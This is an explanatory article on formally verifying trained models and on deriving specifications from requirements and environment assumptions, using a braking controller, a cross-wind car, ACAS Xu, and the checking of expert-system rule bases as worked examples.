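# Formally checking what a machine-learning system has learned: consistency of its rules and compliance with critical requirements

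## Learned decisions, rules and requirements

Formal verification of machine learning uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained model behaves on every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Its methods come from software verification. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) recounts that software verification took shape in the late 1960s and that the avionics industry now uses it as part of certifying flight software. These methods are awkward to apply to a trained model because no programmer wrote down what it should do in each situation; a training procedure adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs fitted a set of examples. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines formal verification as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system's behaviour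 and guarantees specified properties of it. The review found 46 studies, from 2020 to mid-2025, that applied such methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings.

### A classifier with two inputs

Most of the subject's difficulties appear even in a very small model, such as a controller that decides whether a car should brake or cruise. Its inputs are the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second, and the gap g to a stationary obstacle ahead, from 0 to 100 metres. Every possible input is a point in a rectangle, and the controller divides the rectangle into a part where it brakes and a part where it cruises. Each part is a decision region, the set of inputs for which the model gives the same decision. The line between them, where the decision changes, is the decision boundary.

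Suppose that the controller is a neural network. It computes two weighted sums, v − 10 and 40 − g, and passes each through the function max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Engineers call this function, and any unit that applies it, a rectified linear unit or ReLU. One more weighted sum gives a score:

s = 2·max(0, v − 10) + max(0, 40 − g) − 20

The car brakes if s is zero or more. Larger ReLU networks repeat the same step in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

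Each unit is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. An activation pattern is a record of which units are on for a given input, so two units allow four patterns. Within any one pattern, the max disappears and the score becomes a linear expression.

| Units that are on | Inputs covered | Score | Brakes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | v ≤ 10, g ≥ 40 | −20 | never |
| gap unit | v ≤ 10, g < 40 | 20 − g | g ≤ 20 |
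| speed unit | v > 10, g ≥ 40 | 2v − 40 | v ≥ 20 |
| both | v > 10, g < 40 | 2v − g | g ≤ 2v |

So the function consists of linear pieces that join without a jump, and the decision boundary is a bent line. The boundary stays at a gap of 20 metres up to a speed of 10, then follows g = 2v (a two-second gap) up to a speed of 20, where it becomes vertical. Above that speed, the car brakes whatever the gap.

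The table describes exactly the same behaviour as the weights. It is also a decision tree that tests whether v exceeds 10, then whether g is below 40, and then makes the comparison in the last column. Each path through the tree is a rule, a statement of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ" that should hold for every input. One such rule is "if v > 10 and g < 40 and g ≤ 2v, brake".

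The same conversion works beyond this example. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that reproduces it exactly. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, give a procedure for controllers that choose among several actions. It starts with all inputs at the root. If some inputs reaching a node could turn a hidden unit on and others could turn it off, the procedure splits the node on that unit. When no such unit remains, it splits on which output is largest, and when that is also settled, it makes a leaf. Because the procedure never creates a branch that no input can reach, the tree stays far smaller than one that splits on every hidden unit regardless.

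### Why nobody reads the rules of a real network

People could inspect hand-written rules directly because someone had written each one for a reason, in terms a colleague would understand. Even so, large rule bases went wrong often enough that a literature on verifying expert systems developed. Learned rules have no author who can explain them, and there are too many to inspect directly.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, trained a tiny network to imitate y = x². The equivalent decision tree had 16 leaves. Pruning the tests whose results earlier tests had already determined left 5, few enough to see that the network had missed the symmetry of the curve. A second toy network separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its tree showed regions that contained no training data but where the network still made decisions. But a first layer of 64 units, small by modern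 standards, already gives 2^64 branches before pruning.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a recurring case in the subject. Its designers had a 2-gigabyte lookup table of advisories, which a prototype replaced with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 activation patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, whose paper *Reluplex* (2017) made these networks a standard test case, consider it impossible to reason about large networks by hand.

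The inputs to ACAS Xu, like those in the braking example, are physical quantities such as distance and angle. When the input is a camera image instead, the network has no separate input for "the gap". Researchers call this difficulty the embedding gap.

### Four different questions

The designer of the braking controller wants the car never to hit the obstacle. That is a requirement, a condition that must hold in the world. The network works only with v and g, so connecting the two takes an environment assumption: a statement about how the world behaves whatever the model does. Assume a dry road on which the brakes take at least 5 metres per second off the speed every second. A car at speed v then needs at most v²/10 metres to stop, and the requirement becomes a specification, a condition on the model's own inputs and outputs: whenever g ≤ v²/10, brake. (This ignores reaction delay and supposes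 that the car starts with room to stop.)

It is easy to ask "is the controller correct?" and mean any of four things.

One question is whether the rules are consistent, meaning that a single model could obey all of them. Suppose that, before anyone has trained a network, one engineer writes a rule that the car must brake above 15 metres per second, and another writes a rule that it must cruise whenever the gap exceeds 80 metres. At 18 metres per second with a gap of 90 metres, both rules apply and require opposite outputs. The rules are therefore inconsistent, even though there is no model yet to compare them with.

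Rules can also be consistent but misdescribe the model. Someone might summarise the network above as "brake if the gap is under 30 metres, otherwise cruise". But the network cruises at speed 5 and gap 25, and brakes at speed 19 and gap 33. The summary is therefore not faithful, meaning that it does not agree with the model on every input in the stated range. The network itself is fine, but anyone who checked the summary instead would find a failure at speed 19 and gap 33, where cruising under the summary's rule would be unsafe because stopping takes 36.1 metres. A different unfaithful summary could hide a real failure.

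If the network is retrained and the final constant comes out as −30 instead of −20, rules read exactly off the new weights would still be consistent and faithful. But at speed 15 and gap 22, the score is 10 + 18 − 30 = −2, so the car cruises when it needs 22.5 metres to stop. This violates the unchanged specification, and the input (15, 22) is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the model breaks its specification. Katz and colleagues found a real counterexample in ACAS Xu. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network was supposed either to repeat that advisory or to report no conflict. Their tool produced an input on which it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the planned remedy was retraining.

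The specification itself can also be at fault. On a wet road, where the brakes are half as effective, the car with the original network needs 45 metres to stop from speed 15. At a gap of 35 metres the network cruises, as the specification permits, and the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes a moment later. This happens even though every rule is consistent and faithful and the model meets its specification.

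A specification can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues checked that ACAS Xu would never score "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks. These networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The tool's result was correct, but the property ruled out acceptable behaviour. Proof is of limited help with this kind of mistake, because someone with knowledge of the real world has to judge whether the formula fits it.

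### Testing and proof

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses a model's specification as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. This is hard to verify because the implication must hold for every x.

One failed test refutes such a claim. Passed tests leave every untried input open, and a network's decision can change in the space between two tests. Add three units to the braking network, and let them subtract from the score a large multiple of

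max(0, v − 12) − 2·max(0, v − 12.001) + max(0, v − 12.002)

This expression is zero except between 12 and 12.002 metres per second, where it forms a narrow spike. With a large enough multiple of it, a car travelling at 12.001 metres per second cruises towards an obstacle one metre away. A grid of tests in steps of a hundredth of a metre per second misses this range. Nobody would build this deliberately, but trained networks are known to react wrongly to very slight changes in their inputs.

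Random testing can limit the estimated failure rate, but it cannot rule out failures. If 1.5 million randomly drawn encounters all pass, one may conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about two in a million encounters drawn in the same way would fail. This is useful, but it does not apply to encounters drawn differently. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to show that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. Testing every possible input is impractical. Two inputs stored as 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second, and each ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

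A proof gets round this by reasoning about pieces instead of points. For the original braking network, take any input with g ≤ v²/10 and go through the table:

- No unit on: v is at most 10, so g would be at most 10, but this piece has g ≥ 40. No such input exists.
- Gap unit on: g is again at most 10, so the score 20 − g is at least 10. The car brakes.
- Speed unit on: g ≥ 40 forces v²/10 ≥ 40, so v is at least 20 and the score 2v − 40 is not negative. The car brakes.
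- Both on: if v ≤ 20, then g ≤ v²/10 ≤ 2v; if v > 20, then g < 40 < 2v. Either way 2v − g is not negative, and the car brakes.

Four short arguments cover infinitely many inputs, with no strip left over for a spike to hide in.

### Solvers, and how hard the problem is

Software does the same job by searching for a failure. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual query, which is whether any input in the permitted range leads, through the network's equations, to an output that violates the specification. A satisfiability solver is a program that either finds values that meet a set of constraints or establishes that none exist. The basic kind handles only true-or-false variables. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also handle arithmetic, which a network's weighted sums require.

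For the braking controller, the constraints would be the ranges of v and g, the equation for s, the condition g ≤ v²/10 and the negated conclusion s < 0. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it proves there are none, the specification holds for every input. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so in practice one would replace the curve v²/10 with straight lines above it, which makes the requirement on the network slightly stricter than physically necessary.

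A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and either proves that the model meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness is essential. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property, and Urban and Miné call the resulting report a false alarm. False alarms are a nuisance, but they do not let an unsafe model into use. People accept incompleteness in exchange for speed. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier must resort to a search that takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one uses an approximation that it can compute quickly.

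Better engineering will probably not remove that exponential. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is coNP-complete if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check and the problem is as hard as any other of that kind. Verification is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works in general for the absence of counterexamples. No method solves a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

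The early proofs that finding a counterexample is NP-complete contained flaws, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs without changing the result. Work since those early proofs has shown hardness for ever simpler networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves NP-hardness for networks with a single layer. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification stays coNP-hard with two layers and one output for practically any choice of input range. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that ruling out a bad input is coNP-complete even for deep networks only four units wide whose sole input is one number between 0 and 1.

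One can always list the linear pieces and check each, as in the proof above. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow like n raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how long satisfiability problems take.

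Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, however. When Katz and colleagues ran their solver on ACAS Xu, it had to guess whether a unit was on or off far less often than it might have with 300 units per network. It settled most of the properties they tried, though some took many hours and it ran out of time on one.

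## Turning knowledge of the environment into a checkable specification

The specification for the braking controller, to brake whenever g ≤ v²/10, came from one fact about brakes and a line of algebra. Most systems need a longer argument. In the 1990s, software engineers worked out how to structure such arguments for lifts and telephone exchanges, and the same structure applies to trained models with little change.

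### Requirement, assumptions and specification

As Pamela Zave tells it, she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled some basic issues, such as what controls an event. Their answer appeared in 1997 as *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the core of it in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

E is the set of environment assumptions, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the environment behaves as E describes and the machine behaves as S describes, the requirement holds. The deduction may use no other facts about the environment, so if it depends on a dry road, E must include "the road is dry".

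R and E both concern the world outside the machine, and one can usually state R without mentioning the machine, as in "when someone presses the button, the lift comes." S may mention only what the machine and the world share, such as a button press or a motor switch. Jackson and Zave (1995) add that the machine must control whatever S constrains, and that S must not depend on the future. "Brake if the gap is about to close" does depend on the future, so someone must turn it into a condition on the present speed and gap before it can be a specification.

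Jackson lists facts about the equipment of a lift that should stop level with a floor. The floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. The controller doesn't measure the car's position directly, but if it follows the rule "when the sensor comes on, switch off the motor", the car stops a quarter of an inch below floor level.

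Some requirements have no specification. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Getting out would be an unshared action, one in which the machine does not participate, as defined in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from *Four dark corners*. Ordinary lift equipment does not detect which passenger pressed which button or which one left. No program can make up for that, so meeting the requirement would mean changing the equipment.

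A trained model shares its inputs and outputs with its environment. A braking network with no input for road wetness cannot brake earlier only when the road is wet. Either someone adds a sensor, or the specification must require the network to always brake as early as it would need to on a wet road.

### A car in a cross-wind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives a full derivation for a small driving problem adapted from earlier work by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind of varying strength. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, with some error. At each time step a neural network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change to the car's sideways velocity.

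The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, so its position, measured from the centre line, must stay between −3 and 3. The environment assumptions are that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and that each step goes as follows:

- The new wind speed is the old wind speed plus the shift.
- The new position is the old position plus the sideways velocity plus the new wind speed.
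- The new reading is the new position plus the sensor error.
- The new velocity is the old velocity plus the network's output.

The car's present position is p and its previous position is q. The sensor readings of these positions are x = p + e and y = q + f, where e and f are the errors. The network's output is c, and the next wind shift is d.

The network has no measurement of the wind, but it can do without one. The car's last movement, p − q, equals its old velocity plus the present wind speed. By the next step the velocity has changed by c and the wind by d, so the car will move by (p − q) + c + d. Its next position is

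p + (p − q) + c + d = 2p − q + c + d

The network does not have p and q either, only the readings. Replacing p with x − e and q with y − f gives

next position = (c + 2x − y) + d − 2e + f

The bracket contains only the network's inputs and output. The other terms come from the environment and add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. So if |c + 2x − y| is below 1.25, the next position is within 1.25 + 1.75 = 3 metres of the centre line, whatever the wind and the sensor do within their limits.

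The expression 2x − y estimates from the readings where the car would end up if it repeated its last movement. The network has to bring that position to within 1.25 metres of zero. If the last two readings were 2.5 and then 3, the estimated position is 3.5, so c must lie between −4.75 and −2.25.

It remains to settle which readings the condition must cover. The obvious choice is −3 to 3, since that is the road, but it is wrong. A car 2.9 metres from the centre is still on the road, and its sensor may report 3.1. If the specification stopped at 3, it would put no limit on what the network did with that reading, and the network could steer the car into the ditch without breaking it. Any car on the road produces readings of at most 3 + 0.25, so the specification is:

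for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

This covers a single step, but the same argument can be repeated for each later step. If the car's last two positions were on the road, both readings are within 3.25, so the condition applies and the next position is on the road too. The argument assumes that the car starts on the centre line with no wind, no sideways velocity and a correct reading, so the first gust can move it by at most 1 metre. Daggitt and colleagues proved the general statement in Agda, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A verifier must still show that a particular trained network meets the condition. The network receives its readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so someone also has to translate the formula to the new scale.

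The derivation also shows how much each assumption affects the bound. With a wind shift of up to w and a sensor error of up to r, the bound becomes 3 − w − 3r. Sensor error counts three times because the network uses the current reading twice and the previous one once. If the error limit doubles to 0.5, the bound drops from 1.25 to 0.5. At an error limit of two-thirds of a metre, the bound is zero and no controller can meet the specification, so more training would not help and the engineers should buy a better sensor.

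### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the engineers wrote down what sensible advice would look like in particular situations, rather than deriving a condition from the requirement that aircraft never collide.

The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers picked nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each combination of these with the five possible previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The advisory with the lowest score is the best. A weak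 turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

Katz and colleagues defined exactly ten properties for these networks. The first four apply to most or all of the networks and the other six to one network each. Property 3 reads, in words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score. To make this checkable they replaced each phrase with an interval:

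| Input | Meaning | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | close | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of intruder | directly ahead | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Relative heading | coming the other way | 3.10 radians or more, where π is exactly opposite |
| Own speed | fast | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | fast | at least 960 feet per second |

They checked it on 42 networks. The three they left out cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so carrying straight on is presumably reasonable.

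The intervals cover far fewer encounters than the sentence does. Two aircraft at these speeds approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so every encounter in the table is less than a second from a collision unless the aircraft are separated by height. The property excludes a head-on intruder at 5,000 feet. It also excludes half of the head-on encounters at the right distance. Relative heading runs from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is as nearly head-on as one at 3.12, but only the second satisfies the condition. A proof of property 3 applies only to the encounters in the table, so quoting the sentence alone overstates what was proved.

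The ten properties together also do not entail that aircraft following the advice will stay apart. Katz and colleagues point to separate work that sought the situations in which no collision can occur with a lookup-table controller of the same family, and they suggest combining that work with their own. Until someone does, the properties serve as sanity checks. A failure is worth investigating, but passing all ten is a much weaker result than the one for the cross-wind car.

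The same ten properties are now a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, count 186 tasks, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Some of these tasks pair a property with a network that the original study deliberately left out for that property. A counterexample in one of those tasks is a fair test of a verifier, but we can learn little about ACAS Xu from it.

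### Specifications from physics, order and expected ranges

In another of the competition's benchmarks, a network predicts how an electricity grid should meet a given demand at acceptable cost, a calculation called optimal power flow. Part of the specification comes from physics, which requires the net power at every junction to equal the sum of the flows in the connected lines. The specification also includes limits on lines, generators and voltages. A network's prediction will rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so the specification limits the worst violation rather than requiring equality.

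The benchmark's designers had to build the power equations into the network itself, as an extra part that outputs the size of each violation, because the competition's file format for specifications had no sines or cosines. (A new version of the format, released in 2026, handles nonlinear operations.) The specification's premise is less solid than its conclusion, because it lets demand vary around a case with a known solution in a way that, Ladner and colleagues note, does not exactly match physical laws. The designers also adjusted the size of the variation and the permitted violation until a simple automated attack no longer found counterexamples easily. This is a good way to make a hard benchmark, but a grid operator would have to base both numbers on what the equipment can withstand.

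Sometimes people know how two outputs should compare without knowing what either should be. Databases estimate how many records a query will return before they run it, and some now use a neural network for this. Nobody knows the right estimate in advance, but a search for customers aged 30 to 50 cannot return fewer records than a search for customers aged 30 to 40. The specification is therefore that widening the range must not lower the estimate. This requirement, called monotonicity, is a relational property, meaning that it compares the model's outputs on two or more inputs. The competition's new format, unlike the old one, lets a specification apply the same network to two inputs.

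The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor measurements. Some of the specifications require the estimate to lie within a given range whenever the measurements lie within given limits. Others require the estimate to be stable, or to move in the right direction, when the measurements shift away from a recorded case. This second group applies only near the recorded cases, so it leaves most of the input space uncovered.

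Some of what engineers know concerns causes rather than ranges. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) worked with two Siemens engineers on a network that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow, which causes a cooling fault. Vibration and cooling faults would therefore tend to occur together in training data, and a network could learn to treat vibration as a sign of overheating, even though some mechanical faults make the motor vibrate without affecting its cooling.

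From a diagram of these causes, the group derived requirements for the data and the model. The training data must include motors that vibrate without a cooling fault, and the model must not diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone. One could write a strict version of the second requirement as a relational specification: changing only the vibration reading must never change the answer from "no fault" to "fault". The group did not write such a specification or explain how to tell whether the diagram contains enough causes.

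### How a derivation goes wrong

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died. An aircraft needs its spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and reverse thrust immediately after landing, but these are dangerous in flight, so the computers must first detect that it is on the ground. One sign they used was compression of the landing gear, but at Warsaw the aircraft touched down so lightly that its left leg did not compress enough to register a landing. The spoilers and reversers came on about nine seconds late, on a wet runway with a strong tailwind.

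In the entailment, R was the requirement that the spoilers and reversers work once the aircraft is on the runway, and S was the specification that they work once the gear is compressed. E linked the two through the assumption that an aircraft on the runway compresses its gear, which was false for nine seconds. A proof that the software met S would have been correct but would have changed nothing. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's description of the braking systems in formal notation and found that this helped expose ambiguities and gaps. Rewriting a description this way takes less work than verification, and a derivation has to start from such descriptions anyway.

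A related mistake is to give a word in the specification the wrong meaning. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson's remedy is to write down, for every basic term, how to recognise the thing it stands for. Assumptions that were true at first can also become false. Installing a system changes its surroundings, and traffic patterns and people's habits are hard to predict.

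A proof can also be worthless when every assumption is true. A specification of the form "if P, then Q" holds automatically when no input satisfies P. Suppose an engineer thinking in kilometres per hour writes "if the speed is above 50 and the gap is below 20 metres, brake", but the braking controller takes speed in metres per second, from 0 to 30. No input satisfies the premise, so a verifier will report the property as proved for any network, including one that never brakes. Property 4 for ACAS Xu comes close to having this problem. It covers an intruder directly ahead and flying away, and it fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so it excludes an encounter whose heading differs by even a thousandth of a degree. A simple defence is to count the recorded inputs that satisfy the premise before trusting a proof.

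Specifications can also be stricter than the requirement, as with the ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks whose behaviour was acceptable. The cross-wind car is a milder example. Suppose the current reading is 3.2 and the car is still on the road. Its position is then at most 3, so the sensor must be reading at least 0.2 too high. The derivation allowed for a reading that was 0.25 too low, which is impossible here. For this reading, c + 2x − y could go up to 2.15, instead of 1.25, before the car could leave the road on that side. A network can therefore violate the specification and still keep the car on the road.

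Excess strictness is the safest of these errors, since it can only lead people to reject a good model. But engineers may then retrain a network to remove faults it does not have. The usual way to be safe about an unknown environment can cause this problem, because it allows the environment more behaviours than it really has. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) expect that in city traffic, with its many road users, this approach will produce so many spurious fault reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

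When a system fails, someone has to decide which part of the entailment to repair. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the scheme to a simulated car that detects pedestrians and brakes. They varied pedestrian size, crossing direction, clothing and weather, and found that the car failed to brake properly for some small children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. A failure within the stated assumptions points to a fault in the system or its requirements, but a failure in extreme fog may mean only that the assumptions lacked a limit on fog.

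The entailment can be repaired by changing the system, the requirement or the assumptions. Changing the assumptions is by far the easiest of these and the most suspect. For example, adding "there is no thick fog" to E restores the entailment, but the car is no safer unless something stops it from driving in fog.

### What practitioners report about car perception

A driving system's perception part works from camera images, so anyone specifying it faces the embedding gap. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies about how they specify such systems.

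The traditional method of dividing requirements among the parts of a system still works at the highest level. One interviewee described starting from a requirement such as colliding with an object no more than once in a billion hours, then dividing it among the parts. The method is harder to apply to trained components. Interviewees found they could often derive a rough accuracy for the system from a requirement on a driving function, but it was much harder to use that accuracy to derive requirements on the training data or on the people who label it. One rejected the whole approach, saying "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements".

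Some of their difficulties are about the meaning of words, as at Three Mile Island. Labellers have to record whether another vehicle is in the same lane, but during a lane change it is unclear which lane one's own car is in. Other difficulties are about coverage. One interviewee asked how to tell whether the data contain enough variety of children, and could not say which dimensions of variation to consider. Numerical targets are just as hard to set. For example, it is unclear whether a detector is good enough if it finds every pedestrian but half of its detections are false.

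The companies rely instead on descriptions of the conditions in which the system may operate, such as types of road and weather. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and it came up in every interview. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it is part of E. The companies combine it with collections of scenarios, which they extend as testing reveals new problems. They can test the system against these, but they lack a statement to put after "for all x" that connects "there is a child on the road" to the pixels.

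One interviewee described running several detectors with different sensors and algorithms to compensate for the weaknesses of any single one, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This allows more reasonable requirements on each detector. But it adds to E the assumption that the detectors seldom fail together, and bad weather can affect several sensors at once.

The study is small. The researchers recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts, and interviewed them in late 2021 and early 2022. It establishes that competent people in several companies had met the same obstacle, but it cannot show how common the obstacle is or whether anyone has since overcome it.

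### Monitoring the assumptions

Seshia and colleagues argue that a formal specification of the perception component may be unnecessary. They propose that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving, which can be stated without reference to pixels. For the component itself, an approximate specification inferred from its behaviour could be enough to guide testing. This is a sensible place to begin, but a proof about the whole vehicle still needs some account of what the camera will deliver and how the network will interpret it.

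The group proposes that designers work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the system to meet its specification, instead of trying to describe everything that could happen in traffic. The system should then check those assumptions while it runs. Ideally they would be the weakest that suffice, so that the guarantee applies as widely as possible. But they must also be quick to check and, where a human operator is involved, easy to explain, so the designers may have to accept stronger ones. In 2017 the group had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

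In the motor project, the diagram implies that vibration should be unrelated to the surrounding temperature. Heyn and colleagues suggest checking this during operation by tracking the correlation between the two and raising an alarm if it passes a threshold, which would indicate that the motor's circumstances no longer match the diagram.

In the cross-wind car example, a monitor can miss a dangerous change in the wind. The car can compare each new reading with the expected value, c + 2x − y. If the wind and sensor assumptions hold, the difference is at most 2, with 1 from the wind and 1 from the sensor errors in three readings. A larger difference proves that an assumption has failed, but a smaller one does not prove that the assumptions hold. With an accurate sensor, the wind could shift by 1.9 without causing an alarm, and a network that only just met its specification could then leave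 the car 3.1 metres from the centre line, off the road. Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because sensor error alone can produce a difference of 1. The check also always comes after the car has moved. To monitor the wind assumption properly, the car would need a wind gauge.

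## Finding contradictions and gaps in explicit rules

Engineers can check rules and specifications for contradictions before training a network. They first did this for expert systems, programs of the 1980s and 1990s that applied a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. The same checks work on rules that people write for a network or extract from one, but rules about numbers need stronger tools than rules about yes-or-no facts.

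### Anomalies in expert systems

A program can find certain faults in a rule base without knowing anything about its subject. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define four kinds:

| Anomaly | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | Permitted inputs lead to conclusions that cannot all be true | Anyone on a graduate course is a graduate student, anyone on an undergraduate course is an undergraduate, and someone takes both |
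| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes no final conclusion | Professors have PhDs, people with PhDs are graduates, and professors are graduates |
| Circularity | Rules feed one another in a loop | Anyone with a degree is a graduate, and any graduate has a degree |
| Deficiency | Some permitted input leads to no conclusion | Small items are cheap and large items are expensive, but no rule covers medium ones |

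They call these anomalies rather than errors because some do no harm. A redundant rule may be a deliberate shortcut that makes the system faster, or it may be a sign that someone left out a condition.

The first tool to check rules for contradictions and gaps was probably the Rule Checker Program, which a Stanford group wrote in 1982 for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. It put the rules in a table and compared every pair. To find missing cases, it went through every combination of input values, which is feasible only for small tables, since 20 yes-or-no inputs have over a million combinations. It detected a conflict only when one rule's conditions included all of the other's. Lockheed's CHECK program (1985) did so only when the conditions were identical. It missed the conflict between "if P and Q, then R" and "if Q, then not R", which contradict each other whenever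 P and Q both hold.

Neither tool looked for conflicts that arise through a chain of rules. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, looked for them by working out every minimal set of raw inputs that leads to each conclusion. Suppose that teaching assistants count as staff, that enrolled teaching assistants count as students, and that nobody may be both. The set for "staff" is {teaching assistant} and the set for "student" is {teaching assistant, enrolled}. The first set is contained in the second, so every enrolled teaching assistant produces a contradiction. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 such sets. In the worst case, the number of sets grows as 3ⁿ for n inputs. Boeing ran a later version on seven of its own systems and found various faults. None came near the worst case,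 but the tool still needed a lot of computation.

Preece's own tool, COVER, found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA and 3M. The simplest checks, such as whether a rule needs a value that no user or other rule can supply, found the largest share of these faults. COVER therefore runs the simplest checks first, then compares pairs of rules, and finally follows chains of rules.

### A consistent set of bad rules

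The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) gives a worked example of what such checks leave out. The example system uses six rules to recommend an investment. Under these rules, a person who buys lottery tickets or owns stocks has a high tolerance for risk, and anyone else has a low one. A person who owns a boat or a luxury car has discretionary income, and anyone else has none. The system recommends stocks to people with both a high risk tolerance and discretionary income, and a bank account to everyone else.

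The income rules leave no gap. If A is "owns a boat" and B is "owns a luxury car", some rule applies whenever "(A or B) or (not A and not B)" is true, which it always is. To prove the rules consistent, the handbook lists conclusions that cannot both hold, such as high and low risk tolerance, and writes out the condition under which the system would reach both. If C stands for lottery tickets and D for stocks, that condition is "(C or D) and (not C and not D)", which is never true. The other parts work the same way, so the rule base is complete and consistent.

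The rule set still fails the requirement that an adviser should recommend only investments the client can afford. It will recommend stocks to someone who bought a boat on credit and plays the lottery. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter from another edition of the handbook, points out that the rules ignore actual income, debt, fixed expenses and age. No logical check could find this flaw, because nothing in the rules mentions debt.

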